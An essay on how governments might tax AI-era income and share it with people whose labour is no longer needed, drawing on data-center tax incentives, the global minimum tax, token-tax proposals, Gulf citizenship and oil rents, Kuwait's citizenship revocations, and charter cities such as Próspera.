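Suppose a firm would make a profit of 125 in an established industrial region but only 100 in a rival region. If the rival taxes profits at 10 percent, the firm could keep 90 by moving. The established region can therefore tax it at up to 28 percent, which also leaves it with 90. A higher rate could be disastrous, because each firm that left would make the region less attractive to the rest, and a later tax cut might not bring them back.

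European history gives this theory some support. Corporate taxes brought in a larger share of GDP in Germany, France and their rich neighbors than in Spain, Portugal, Ireland and Greece. The gap widened until the mid-1980s even as trade became freer, then narrowed mostly because the poorer countries collected more.

AI companies may be harder for governments to keep. In Baldwin and Krugman's model, the advantage of a central location is greatest when trade is moderately costly. If trade were free, a firm could serve its customers equally well from anywhere, and AI services already cross borders at almost no cost. AI companies also cluster to be near skilled researchers, but this would matter less if AI did more of the research. Governments in the same region can also undercut each other's taxes, so California might lose companies to Texas even if it had little reason to worry about losing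 them to Portugal. *Intra-regional Tax Competition and Economic Geography* (2007) extends the model to four countries in two regions and finds that a race to the bottom is still possible.

### Corporate tax rates fell, but welfare states did not shrink

Some political scientists argue that competition for capital has turned the welfare state into a "competition state," which cuts taxes and benefits to please investors. Genschel and Seelkopf, in *The Competition State*, checked this claim against tax data from 21 rich countries. The average corporate tax rate fell from 46 percent in the late 1980s to 29 percent in the late 2000s. But total tax revenue rose slightly, from 35.9 to 37.0 percent of GDP, and even corporate tax revenue rose, from 2.7 to 3.8 percent of GDP.

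Small countries cut their corporate tax rates the most. Ireland's fell from 48 to 13 percent, and its corporate tax revenue rose from 1.2 to 3.1 percent of GDP. A small country with 1 billion in domestic profits that cut its rate from 30 to 12 percent would lose 180 million on those profits, but gain 600 million if the cut attracted 5 billion in profits from abroad. A country with 100 billion in domestic profits would lose 18 billion to attract the same 5 billion. Competition can therefore help pay for a welfare state in a small country, although the standard theory implies that large countries lose more than small ones gain.

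These figures are reassuring, but they come from a period when governments could also tax wages. Workers seldom move abroad to pay less tax, and Genschel and Seelkopf found no sign that competition affected taxes on labor. If wages became a small share of income, governments would have to raise much more from capital, the part of the tax base where competition has been strongest.

### What American states pay for data centers

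According to News From The States, 38 American states offer tax incentives for data centers, and 14 do not report what they cost. Most of the money goes on sales tax exemptions for servers and other equipment. Hong (2026) writes in *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* that the cost keeps growing after construction because equipment for AI computing may last as little as three years. A $5 billion data center could therefore easily spend $1 billion a year on replacements, which would make an exemption from a 6 percent sales tax worth $60 million a year.

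Ohio, Texas and Georgia all underestimated the cost of their data center tax exemptions. Ohio expected to give up $136 million in fiscal 2025, but the exemption cost nearly $1.6 billion that year, according to Fortune (2026). Texas had expected to lose about $130 million in 2025, but AJC (2026) reports that the figure passed $1 billion. AutoInformed, citing the research group Good Jobs First, puts Georgia's expected loss for fiscal 2026 at $2.5 billion, more than seven times the earlier estimate.

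According to the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), the state gave up $474.2 million in fiscal 2025 through its tax exemption for data centers, although 70 percent of the data centers would have existed without it. The audit attributes 8,505 construction jobs and 1,641 operations jobs to the exemption, at a cost of $42,646 per job. But construction jobs are temporary, and if the state's whole net cost is divided among the operations jobs alone, each one cost about $264,000 that year and paid about $90,000.

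The exemption brought in only $41.5 million in new state tax revenue. If Georgia had charged the full tax and lost 30 percent of its data centers, it would have collected roughly $330 million from the rest. By the same arithmetic, the state's budget would have come out slightly ahead even if three quarters of them had left. The 70 percent figure is hard to verify, since any company seeking a tax break will say it could go elsewhere, but the conclusion holds even if the figure is inexact.

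The audit also estimates that the exemption added about $1.3 billion to Georgia's economy, far more than it cost. This is a fair argument for the exemption as long as residents earn part of that money as wages, but people whose labor nobody needed would benefit mainly from the tax revenue.

Local governments can gain from a project that loses the state money, because they can tax the buildings. The audit describes a typical complex near Atlanta, worth more than $2 billion, that would pay $27.8 million in property tax even after local tax breaks.

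The National Taxpayers Union objects to calling these exemptions subsidies, because a sales tax should fall on what consumers buy, and states commonly exempt the equipment businesses use to make it. This is sound tax theory, but it works only if the state taxes the final product. If it taxes neither the servers nor the AI services they provide, its residents get little from either.

The evidence on jobs is mixed. Hong reports that a Georgia Tech study found employment about 3.5 percent higher and wages 5 percent higher after a data center opened, but electricity prices also rose by about 5 percent. The gains were negligible in less populous counties, according to another article in Fortune (2026). A Brookings study of about 1,500 data centers found smaller benefits. Estimates that ignore existing growth exaggerate the job gains threefold, according to the Brookings report, quoted in Straight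 Arrow News' *The big reason small cities want data centers*. Companies often promise few jobs. Those receiving Ohio's exemption, excluding Amazon, pledged about 30 per facility, according to Signal Ohio.

### The backlash of 2026

PBS Wisconsin reports that 44 of the 45 data center bills in state legislatures in 2021 and 2022 offered incentives. In 2026, only 61 of 262 dealt with incentives, and most of the others concerned energy, the environment or transparency. Ohio's governor stopped granting new tax exemptions to data centers, and Virginia's legislature ended its regular session without a budget because of a dispute over the state's exemption. Texas paused grid approvals, and data centers that cannot get electricity have little use for a tax break.

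Other politicians wanted to halt construction. In March Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a national moratorium, according to Bahar and Wright's *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets*. In April Maine's legislature sent the governor a bill to ban data centers larger than 20 megawatts until November 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Several States Didn’t Report Losses From Data Center Tax Breaks, Study Says* (2026). By November voters were voting against data centers in almost every local ballot measure.

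Local opposition gives residents leverage that does not depend on their labor, because a company needs permission to build and residents can object in a referendum or at a zoning hearing. They could use that leverage to demand a share of the revenue instead of just stopping projects. This demand works best if other places refuse to undercut them.

Governments abroad are eager to attract data centers and AI firms. After Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019, many developers built across the border in Johor, Malaysia. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, whose rulers do not need to win a referendum before building. Saudi Arabia launched a state-owned AI company, Humain, the same month. India's budget of February 2026 offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell abroad from Indian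 data centers.

Some governments may want access to AI more than taxes or jobs. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, suggests in 80,000 Hours' *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026) that countries without leading AI companies should build data centers quickly and offer the capacity to American companies. In return, they should insist on getting new models as soon as American customers do. This could protect a country's businesses and security, but people without work would benefit only if their government chose to share the gains.

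### Which parts of AI production can move

A trained AI model is a set of files, and its owner can copy it to another country in hours if export rules allow. The owner can also move profits abroad without moving any servers. Suppose an AI company earns 100 from customers in a country with a 25 percent tax, then pays 90 to its subsidiary in a country with a 5 percent tax for the right to use the model. Its total tax falls from 25 to 7. Ireland's GDP grew by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies had shifted intellectual property and other assets there on paper.

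Governments bid for data centers before construction starts, while companies can still choose another location. After that, a data center is mostly fixed in place, like land or a power plant. A government could therefore promise low taxes and raise them once the building was finished. Companies know this and want long guarantees. Illinois, for example, offers tax exemptions for up to 20 years.

Even after finishing a data center, a company is not completely tied to the site. Hong notes that electrical systems and structures can last more than 20 years, but the company has to replace its AI servers much sooner and could install the new ones elsewhere. It can also send computing work to another site almost instantly. The electricity connection keeps the company in place, because getting one at a new site may take years. A state could tax a finished site up to the value of already having that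 connection, just as Baldwin and Krugman's industrial region taxes the value of its location. The limit would fall as electricity became easier to get elsewhere.

### The global minimum tax and its American exception

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15 percent tax on their profits in every country where they operate. If the subsidiary in the earlier example pays 5 percent on its profit of 90, another country where the group operates can collect the missing 10 percent, or 9. The low-tax country gains nothing by leaving that tax for another country to collect, so it has a reason to charge 15 percent itself. Ireland and the United Arab Emirates now do this for large multinationals.

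Competition for data centers can continue under these rules. They cover taxes on profit, so American states can still waive sales tax. They also exempt an amount of profit based on a company's payroll and physical assets. The rate for assets will eventually be 5 percent, so $5 billion of buildings and equipment would exempt $250 million of profit a year. The exemption is meant to favor real activity over paper profits, but a data center qualifies even if it employs hardly anyone.

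The United States never put the 15 percent rules into law, and in January 2025 Donald Trump declared that the agreement had no force there. Congress then considered extra taxes on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies, but dropped the idea after the other G7 governments agreed in June to exempt those companies. In January 2026 the wider group of about 145 countries accepted a "side-by-side" arrangement. Other countries can still charge American multinationals the minimum on profits earned within their borders, but can no longer collect a top-up on profits earned elsewhere, including in the United States.

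The exemption covers tax years starting in 2026, but countries have to write it into their own laws, and they plan to review its effects by 2029. The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, at roughly 13 or 14 percent, but it lets companies average their taxes across high-tax and low-tax countries. Most leading AI companies are American, so the agreement is weakest for the companies that a government trying to tax AI profits would most need it to cover.

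### Taxing AI where people use it

A company can move its profits to another country more easily than it can move its customers. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. At a 10 percent rate, the Greek government would collect 10 cents when a customer in Greece bought $1 worth of tokens. The company could not reduce the tax by moving its servers from Ohio to Abu Dhabi.

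Companies might still report too few tokens. Irwin and colleagues want cloud providers, which run the computers, to check the count without seeing inside the model. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount based on average use, much as Norway has taxed oil using standard prices. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's workings, which Irwin and colleagues admit is the only method that would work today. A company that runs a free model on its own computers would escape all three, so they suggest an international register of advanced chips.

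Leicht opposes token taxes because they discourage people from using AI. He prefers taxing corporate profits, and thinks data centers make this easier because companies that depend on them cannot move entirely to tax havens. He expects most treasuries to face a severe loss of revenue as income shifts from wages to capital, and sees no clean solution.

Irwin and colleagues present the tax partly as a way to stop favoring machines over workers, but they would exempt AI that one business sells to another. An insurer that bought AI to replace its clerks would therefore pay no tax on it. The exemption avoids taxing the same product repeatedly, and the government could still tax the insurance when customers bought it. But that would be an ordinary consumption tax, which many countries already charge on digital services from abroad.

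American retaliation is a more immediate obstacle. In June 2025 Canada dropped its tax on large digital companies, most of them American, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues think a coalition of countries could better resist such pressure, and the European Union's market is probably large enough to make the attempt worthwhile. Bangladesh would have much less bargaining power. It would also have less to tax, because people who had lost their wages to foreign machines could not buy many tokens.

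## Citizenship in the Gulf monarchies

Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates use some of their large oil or gas incomes to fund welfare states for their citizens, without taxing wages. Citizens are treated better than foreigners in these countries, even though foreigners do most of the private-sector work and rulers need their labor more.

### Who works and who benefits

At the end of June 2026, 1.56 million of Kuwait's 5.31 million residents were citizens, according to Madhyamam's *Indians remain Kuwait’s largest expatriate community as population reaches 5.31 million*. Kuwaitis made up 14 percent of the workforce but held three quarters of government jobs.

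Qatar and the United Arab Emirates do not publish how many of their residents are citizens. Foreigners made up about 88 percent of Qatar's population in 2022, according to Migration Information Source's *As the Gulf Region Seeks a Pivot*. The last estimate of Emirati citizens in GLMM's population tables, *GCC*, was 1.33 million in 2022. The Emirates had 11.3 million residents in 2024, so probably about one in eight was a citizen.

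Citizens of all three countries get free health care, free education through university, marriage grants, cheap utilities, and housing grants or interest-free loans, according to the political scientist Michael Herb in *The Wages of Oil*. Most working citizens have government jobs, at high wages that the government sets. Many of these jobs produce little, so the salaries are partly a way of sharing out oil money.

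Foreigners earn whatever the market pays. Under the kafala system, a citizen or local company must sponsor each foreign worker. Sponsors could traditionally stop workers from changing jobs or leaving the country. In neighboring Saudi Arabia, which has a similar system, male citizens earned two to seven times as much as foreign men in the same type of occupation in 2012.

Doing necessary work protects people only if they can safely refuse to do it. The Gulf economies would stop without foreign workers, but these workers have little bargaining power because employers can replace them with others from abroad and governments can deport anyone who strikes.

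### The arithmetic of sharing rent

Admitting newcomers on equal terms reduces every citizen's share of oil money, as it would with a shared AI income. If 1 million citizens share 100 billion a year, each gets 100,000, and admitting 100,000 more people would cut each share to about 90,900.

Newcomers might also add to the fund. If N citizens share an income of R, a newcomer who adds x raises everyone's share only if x is greater than R/N. In this example, a newcomer would have to add more than 100,000 a year. An engineer whose work was worth 60,000 would make the citizens poorer if she became one of them, but they would gain 20,000 by hiring her for 40,000. Citizens therefore do best by letting people in as workers but not making them citizens. If the oil income doubled, a newcomer would have to add twice as much to be worth accepting as a citizen.

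The same arithmetic gives citizens a reason to expel each other. If the state removed one citizen in five, the rest would get 125,000 each. They might still object, because the state could remove any of them next.

### How rivalry gave more Kuwaitis a vote

Before oil, Kuwait's rulers depended on merchants for revenue. Around 1910 several leading pearl merchants left for Bahrain to protest taxes, and the ruler had to persuade them to return. In 1938 merchants set up a council that took over much of the government, but the ruler dissolved it within months.

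Oil made rulers less dependent on the merchants' money. In *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990), the political scientist Jill Crystal argues that the merchants then gave up formal power in exchange for wealth, in an unspoken bargain with the rulers. According to MERIP's *Oil, Gas and the Future of Arab Gulf Countries* (1997), Gulf rulers also came to rely on foreign states for military protection instead of groups at home.

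When Kuwait became independent in 1961, Iraq claimed it, which gave Kuwait's rulers a reason to seek support at home. The constitution of 1962 created an elected National Assembly with real influence. A majority of its members had to approve the emir's choice of crown prince.

That rule led rivals within the ruling family to compete for votes. New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate* describes how Jaber al-Ali al-Sabah, who hoped to become crown prince, registered large numbers of Bedouins as "citizens by origin," a category meant for families who had settled in Kuwait before 1920. Only citizens in this category could run for parliament. Crystal found that the Bedouin share of voters rose from 21 percent in 1963 to 45 percent in 1975, and that the number of Bedouins in the 50-seat parliament rose from 14 to 23.

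Jaber al-Ali wanted the Bedouins' votes, not their labor, much as Disraeli had wanted an advantage over the Liberals in 1867. But he never became crown prince, and his new voters could not protect the parliament they helped elect. One emir dissolved it in 1976 and another in 1986, both times unconstitutionally.

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the ruling family fled. At a meeting in Saudi Arabia that October, the family promised exiled Kuwaitis that it would restore the constitution. According to New Lines Magazine, leading members of the family had decided that a more open parliament would improve Kuwait's standing abroad and give them more legitimacy in another crisis. An American-led coalition drove out the Iraqi army in early 1991, and Kuwaitis elected a new parliament in October 1992.

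Kuwait's parliament gave full political rights to the children of naturalized citizens in 1994 and to women in 2005. Both groups were already citizens with a claim to benefits, so letting them vote did not reduce anyone's share of the oil money. But granting citizenship to the Bidoon, roughly 100,000 stateless people, many from families that have lived in Kuwait for generations, would have increased the number of people sharing the money. The opposition campaigned for it, but most of the Bidoon remained stateless.

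### What parliament won for citizens

In January 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, Kuwait's emir gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,600) and more than a year of free basic foods. Members of parliament pressed for higher government pay and relief from personal debts.

Qatar and the United Arab Emirates provide benefits similar to Kuwait's but have never had a parliament with comparable power, so competition for votes is unlikely to be the main reason Gulf citizens live well. A large income and a small number of citizens explain more. Unlike citizens of the other two states, Kuwaitis had representatives who could question ministers and block policies they disliked.

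Kuwaiti citizens used their political power as people who lived on oil income. *A Nation of Bureaucrats* (Herb 2009) points out that Kuwait's private economy pays little tax and employs few citizens, so citizens have only a small stake in its success. According to TRT World's *Kuwait's Parliament dissolved again, new polls in coming months*, conflict between parliament and the government also held up investment and reforms meant to reduce the country's reliance on oil. Voters who lived on income from AI might likewise care more about the size of their payments than about the rest of the economy.

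### Kuwait takes citizenship away

Kuwait's emir, Meshal al-Ahmad al-Sabah, came to power in December 2023 and complained about the "citizenship issue" in his first speech to parliament. He dissolved parliament in February 2024. Voters elected a new one in April, but he dissolved it in May before it had met, and suspended several articles of the constitution.

On March 4, 2024, Kuwait's government took citizenship from eleven people, and later that month from a dozen more. It also opened a hotline for citizens to report anyone they suspected of having false papers or a second nationality. The numbers grew rapidly from October. In August 2025 the interior minister put the total at nearly 50,000, according to The National's *Everyone 'under review' as Kuwait revokes citizenship of nearly 50,000 people* (2025). The Newsroom Initiative, which monitors Kuwait's official gazette, had counted 71,059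 cases by April 15, 2026, or 4.6 percent of citizens.

Most of the people who lost their Kuwaiti citizenship had obtained it legally, according to New Lines Magazine, though the government says it is correcting fraud. The Newsroom Initiative estimates that 31,703 women who had become Kuwaiti by marriage lost their citizenship within about eight weeks. Many had given up another nationality to become Kuwaiti. One mother lost the state allowance for widows and housewives she had been living on and did not know how she would pay her rent.

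An anonymous Kuwaiti academic told the magazine that the total could reach 250,000 to 300,000 once spouses, children and grandchildren were included. That would be nearly one citizen in five. Official population figures do not yet show a loss on that scale. The number of citizens grew by almost 30,000 a year before the campaign but fell by about 5,000 in 2025, according to The Times Kuwait's *Kuwait records rise in population, with surge in expat numbers*. If the earlier growth had continued, the 2025 count would have been about 35,000 higher, though the figures may lag behind the decrees.

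A decree that took effect in April 2026 also treats the Kuwaiti government's citizenship decisions as sovereign acts, which leaves the courts little power to review them. In July the government stopped naturalizing foreigners altogether, according to ADHRB's *Kuwait’s citizenship law overhaul amid mass revocations and growing human rights concerns* (2026). In August naturalized citizens lost the right to vote, which they used to gain after 30 years (Khaleej Times, *Kuwait amends nationality law; naturalised citizens no longer eligible to vote*, 2026). Wealth does not guarantee protection, since the 415 people who lost their citizenship in early October included a billionaire, Mahmoud Haidar (The National, *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown*, 2026).

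Money may be part of Kuwait's motive for revoking citizenship. bne IntelliNews' *Kuwait citizenship purge tops 50,000 as new decree tightens revocation rules* (2026) connects the revocations to years of budget deficits, which worsened in 2026 when war with Iran cut off Kuwait's oil exports through the Strait of Hormuz. But if the money were split equally among citizens, removing 4.6 percent of them would raise everyone else's share by less than 5 percent. Politics probably matters more, since Bedouins made up most of the naturalized population and had become the core of the parliamentary opposition. A former member of parliament told New Lines Magazine that the real target was Kuwaiti democracy.

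After the 2016 election, some members of parliament tried to make citizenship more secure by proposing that judges decide on withdrawals. A group of journalists, politicians and businesspeople from long-established families campaigned against the idea and defeated it. Still, mass withdrawals began only once there was no parliament to object. The rivalry that had brought Bedouins into politics also left them exposed to losing their citizenship, because the government can now present Jaber al-Ali's registrations as fraud.

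Kuwait's withdrawals of citizenship continued after the UN human rights office said in May 2025 that it was deeply concerned. New Zealand has gone further, suspending visa-free entry for Kuwaitis for three months from November 12, 2026 because of uncertainty about who is still a citizen (Legit.ng's *New Zealand Announces Visa-Free Entry Suspension for Citizens of 1 Country*). Only about 88 Kuwaitis a month visit New Zealand, but if larger countries did the same, the withdrawals would make travel harder for the citizens they are supposed to benefit.

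### Qatar's labor reforms before the World Cup

Qatar's foreign workers got more help from abroad. In December 2010 FIFA, the governing body of world soccer, chose Qatar to host the 2022 World Cup. Journalists and trade unions then publicized unpaid wages and deaths among the migrants building the country's stadiums, roads and hotels. In 2014 workers' delegates to the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, filed a complaint that could have led to a formal inquiry into forced labor. The ILO closed the case in November 2017, after Qatar agreed to a program of reforms.

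Qatar wanted the 2022 World Cup to improve its reputation, and its critics could use the start of the tournament as a deadline. Qatar may also have needed foreign support more than usual, since Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt had cut off trade and travel with it in June 2017.

A 2015 law in Qatar let workers change employers once a fixed contract ended. Qatar abolished exit permits for most workers in 2018 and for most of the rest, including domestic workers, in 2020. Law 19 of 2020 let workers change jobs without their employer's consent. In March 2021 a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals a month, about $275, took effect for all workers.

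Enforcement was uneven. The ILO reported that the government approved roughly 350,000 job changes in the two years after the 2020 law, so many workers did benefit. But Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch found that some employers retaliated by canceling residence permits or reporting workers as runaways. Others still paid wages months late.

The main legal changes outlasted the tournament, although contracts may still require workers to tell their employer before leaving the country or to serve a minimum period before changing jobs. The minimum wage was still 1,000 riyals in January 2026, according to Trading Economics, so inflation had reduced its value. In 2024 FIFA announced a $50 million legacy fund for international causes such as refugees and public health, but the fund included no compensation for the families of workers who had died.

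The reforms also suited Qatar's own economic plans. Migration Information Source explains that Gulf governments wanted workers to move more easily to the companies that needed them. Foreigners without jobs gained almost nothing, because most still needed work to stay in the country. No reform gave foreign workers a share of the gas income.

### Long visas for wealthy and skilled foreigners

Gulf governments offer better terms to foreigners who bring money or scarce skills. In 2018 the United Arab Emirates created renewable "golden visas" that let investors, entrepreneurs and some researchers stay for five or ten years. Qatar introduced a long-term residence program the same year. In 2019 Saudi Arabia began offering permanent residence for 800,000 riyals, about $213,000. Kuwait now offers investors permits for up to 15 years and property owners permits for up to 10, according to Jamiu in *Kuwait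 Extends Residence Permits to 10 Years for 3 Categories of Foreigners*.

These visas grant residence but not citizenship, so investors can bring in capital without reducing any citizen's share of the rent. Since 2021, the United Arab Emirates has also allowed some investors and professionals to become citizens, but only if a ruler's court or another senior body nominates them.

The competition has changed less for everyone else. In Saudi Arabia, the number of highly skilled foreigners in private-sector jobs grew by 48 percent between early 2022 and mid-2024, but they were still only about 16 percent of the sector's foreign workers. The country's huge building projects still needed laborers.

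### Oil states and AI states

Like the Gulf monarchies, a government that lived on AI income could support citizens whose work it did not need, and those citizens would have a reason to keep others from gaining citizenship. Kuwait also shows that citizenship is insecure when the people who can revoke it face few limits.

Most AI economies would have far more citizens than the Gulf monarchies. Giving 100,000 dollars a year to each of about 340 million Americans would cost 34 trillion dollars, roughly what the American economy now produces in a year. A large country might pay each citizen much less, unless AI made it many times richer. Citizens would then gain less from excluding each newcomer, but people living on small payments would also feel any cut more.

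The Gulf monarchies still depend on human labor, though little of it comes from their citizens. About 2.8 million foreigners work in Kuwait. If machines replaced them, Kuwaitis could keep their oil income and save on wages, while most of the foreigners would lose their jobs and their right to stay. More than a million Indians live in Kuwait, and those who had to leave could claim support only from India, which has no share in Kuwait's oil.

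## Charter cities, seasteads and network states

A foreign worker who loses his job in Kuwait can move only to a country that will let him in, and most countries prefer workers and investors. Some economists and entrepreneurs want to give people more places to choose from, and have proposed new cities, floating towns and even new countries that would have to satisfy their residents to keep them.

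### Choosing a government by moving

Much of the theory behind these proposals comes from the economist Charles Tiebout. Economists in the 1950s saw no good way to find out how much people wanted a public good, because someone who wanted a park could keep quiet and let others pay for it. Tiebout argued in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956) that people reveal what they want from local government by choosing where to live. Parents can move to a town that spends heavily on schools, and golfers can move to one with a public course.

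His model makes seven assumptions:

1. People can move freely, and they go wherever the services and taxes suit them best.
2. They know what every community offers.
3. They have many communities to choose from.
4. Jobs do not limit where they can live.
5. One community's services neither help nor harm its neighbors.
6. Each community has a size at which its services cost least per resident, because something, such as its beach, cannot grow.
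7. Communities below that size try to attract people, and those above it try to lose them.

Tiebout explains the fourth assumption by supposing that everyone is "living on dividend income." The Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax havens, ridicules this because it means nobody does any real work. But automation could make it a fair description of people who own shares in the machines. They could live anywhere, and towns would compete for them. The model does not describe people with neither jobs nor shares, who would have no dividends to live on. Tiebout treats the distribution of income as a separate problem.

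His seventh assumption gives a small town a reason to want new residents only if they pay more than they add to its costs. Suppose a town spends 10 million a year on fixed costs, such as roads, and another 5,000 on each resident. Split equally, the bill is 15,000 each with 1,000 residents and 10,000 each with 2,000. A newcomer reduces the other residents' bills only by paying more than 5,000, and one who pays nothing increases them, however empty the town is.

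Tiebout also expected towns at their ideal size to keep people out with zoning laws and unspoken agreements among real estate agents. His examples of towns looking for residents included Levittown, near New York, where the builder refused to sell to Black families.

### Three proposals

Charter cities, seasteads and network states would all let people choose among governments as Tiebout's families choose among suburbs.

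| | Charter city | Seastead | Network state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who governs | Officials backed by a foreign government | The owners of a floating platform, or a government they set up | A founder |
| Who may enter | Anyone who accepts the city's charter | People who buy or rent space | Applicants the community accepts |
| Who pays | Investors, who earn rents and fees | Residents | Members |
| Who hears appeals | Courts that the foreign government supports | Whoever the residents' contract names | The founder, or whoever the members' contract names |

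The economist Paul Romer proposed charter cities in 2009. A poor country would set aside empty land for a new city, and a trusted foreign government would help enforce the city's rules, much as Britain once did in Hong Kong. This is the proposal most open to poor people, but Romer expected them to come for jobs, and a city with automated factories would have less reason to admit them. Honduras adopted a version of his plan in 2011 and intended to let residents appeal to judges in Mauritius. Romer withdrew in 2012 after officials made a deal with a private developer without telling the commission he had expected to lead.

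Patri Friedman and Wayne Gramlich founded the Seasteading Institute in 2008 with money from the investor Peter Thiel. They imagined floating homes that a dissatisfied household could detach and tow to another community. This would make moving easier, and Tiebout recognized that his model works less well when moving is hard. But building at sea is expensive, and international law gives coastal states control over artificial islands up to 200 nautical miles from shore. French Polynesia signed a preliminary agreement with the institute in 2017 but dropped the project after local opposition. In 2019 the Thai navy towed away a couple's small floating home off Phuket.

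In a 2022 book, the technology investor Balaji Srinivasan described a network state as an online community that raises money from its members, buys land in several countries and eventually asks existing states to recognize it. No state has recognized one. In 2024 Srinivasan opened the Network School in Johor, Malaysia, where members pay upwards of $1,000 a month for a room and meals. His plan protects people who disagree with a network state's founder mainly by letting them leave, which is little help to someone who has nowhere else to go.

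### Próspera

Honduras has gone furthest in letting a private company run a city. Its Supreme Court ruled against the first charter city law in October 2012. Congress then removed four judges, amended the constitution in January 2013 and passed a similar law later that year, according to PeaceLink's *Torna l'offensiva per privatizzare intere porzioni del Paese*. The new law let investors run Zones for Employment and Economic Development (ZEDEs) with their own taxes, courts and police. Romer had wanted a foreign government to provide oversight, but a committee chosen by the Honduran government oversaw the ZEDEs.

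Próspera, on the Caribbean island of Roatán, is the best known of the three zones that opened. An American company, Honduras Próspera Inc., runs it. *Brave new world, same old masters*, in IPS Journal, reports that about 1,700 people say they have become residents, which requires a lump-sum tax of $5,000 and at least seven days a year in the zone. The tax equals 1 percent of a $500,000 income and all of a $5,000 income. Companies pay 1 percent of their sales, while the national tax is 25 percent of profits. A company with $100 in sales and $20 in profit would pay $1 in Próspera and $5 elsewhere in Honduras.

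Residents elect five of the nine members of Próspera's council. The company appoints the other four, and new rules need six votes, so the company can block any new rule. Mondaq's *Arbitration In Próspera* explains that the ZEDE law requires arbitration for disputes over contracts and property. Próspera's charter also sends most other disputes in the zone to arbitrators, including disputes with Próspera's officials, unless a contract provides otherwise.

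The zone's neighbors had less say. In 2020 people in the nearby village of Crawfish Rock protested that nobody had properly consulted them.

Erick Brimen, the company's chief executive, says Próspera had about 600 companies and 3,500 jobs at its peak, according to El Heraldo's *Zede en Honduras*. Zolitur, an older tax-free zone covering the same islands, operates under ordinary Honduran law. Its director told La Prensa for *Veinte años de Zolitur en Roatán* that it has about 330 companies and 7,000 direct jobs. It also raises 227 million lempiras (roughly $8 million) a year and spends up to 80 percent of this on projects such as schools, clinics and clean water. The comparison is not quite fair to Próspera, because Zolitur is larger and started more than a decade earlier, but it shows that a zone can offer tax breaks and pay for public services without a private government.

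### The repeal and the claim against Honduras

The Honduran Congress repealed the ZEDE law in April 2022, under the left-wing president Xiomara Castro. Honduras Próspera Inc. responded with a claim for $10.7 billion, about a third of the country's annual output, at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body that hears cases between governments and foreign investors. The company says Honduras had guaranteed its rights for 50 years.

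Honduras left ICSID in August 2024, but the case continued. In September its Supreme Court declared that the ZEDEs had been unconstitutional from the beginning. The government argued that the company should have gone to Honduran courts first. According to Proceso Digital's *Honduras pierde primera batalla ante CIADI por demanda de Honduras Prospera Inc*, the tribunal disagreed because the Supreme Court had already upheld the repeal and another case would have been useless.

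The company has since reduced its claim to $1.63 billion, or about $150 per Honduran. Javier Briceño, a lawyer quoted in El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026), expects a ruling in 2028.

Próspera seemed to have gained a protector when Nasry Asfura became president of Honduras in January 2026. His party had created the ZEDEs, and Donald Trump had endorsed him. IPS Journal predicted that attempts to stop the project would fail for the time being. Asfura took the country back into ICSID in August. But his government's lawyers were no friendlier than Castro's, according to *Próspera Under Attack* in Stone Cold Truth, a newsletter by Trump's ally Roger Stone that strongly supports the zone. Stone says an official refused even to sign for a letter proposing settlement talks in March.

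On September 15 a Próspera official, Jorge Colindres, swore in a "civil prosecutor" who could, among other powers, force people to pay taxes. The government's lawyers then filed a criminal complaint accusing Colindres and the prosecutor of treason, according to El Heraldo's *PGR acusa a dos figuras de ZEDE Próspera por traición*. Próspera proposed talks on September 22 (El Heraldo, 2026). In late 2026 its companies were still operating, but without the legal regime that had attracted them. La Prensa's *PGR reduce en 68% los pagos a bufetes internacionales durante 2026* (2026) reports that the arbitration claim was still pending.

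Próspera's investors could take Honduras to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID) because they were foreigners with money at stake. ICSID compensates only investors, so the villagers of Crawfish Rock could not bring such a claim, and neither could a person without work who had moved to a charter city and then lost the right to live there.

### Freedom cities and a technology park

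In March 2023 Trump proposed a contest to build up to ten "freedom cities" on US federal land. A group with links to Próspera later lobbied for a law that would exempt such cities from some federal regulations. Congress had not created any by the end of 2025. Using federal land is also politically difficult. In June 2025 Senator Mike Lee dropped a plan to sell some of it for housing after other western Republicans objected.

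People in a freedom city would have stronger rights than people in Próspera, because they could still vote in national elections and go to federal court. In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the Supreme Court ruled that even a town owned by a company had to respect free speech. California had made it a crime to bring poor people into the state, and in *Edwards v. California* (1941) the Court overturned the conviction of a man who had driven his unemployed brother-in-law there. A freedom city therefore could not easily ban newcomers for being poor, but it could still keep them out by building only expensive houses.

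In 2026 a company called New Land LLC promoted a "Ciudad Blanca Tech Park" in La Mosquitia, a largely Indigenous region of Honduras. Política Argentina's *Ciudad "autónoma" en Honduras* (2026) reports that local leaders compared the plan to the ZEDEs and said nobody had consulted them. Próspera had drawn the same complaint earlier.

### Would competition from new cities help people who stay?

Advocates say new cities let people test better rules on a small scale. Shenzhen is their best example. China made it a special economic zone in 1980 and later extended many of its market reforms to the rest of the country. But Shenzhen had the national government's support and attracted millions of migrants because its factories needed workers. For decades most of those migrants lacked full access to local schools and benefits.

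Supporters of Próspera describe it as private government that can compete with state bureaucracies, while critics see a corporate enclave with little democratic control, according to El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026). Próspera has only 1,700 residents, many of them foreigners, which is too few to put much pressure on the government of Honduras, a country of more than ten million. A larger zone could draw away taxpayers and companies, but Honduras might then have to cut taxes to keep them, leaving less public money for everyone else.

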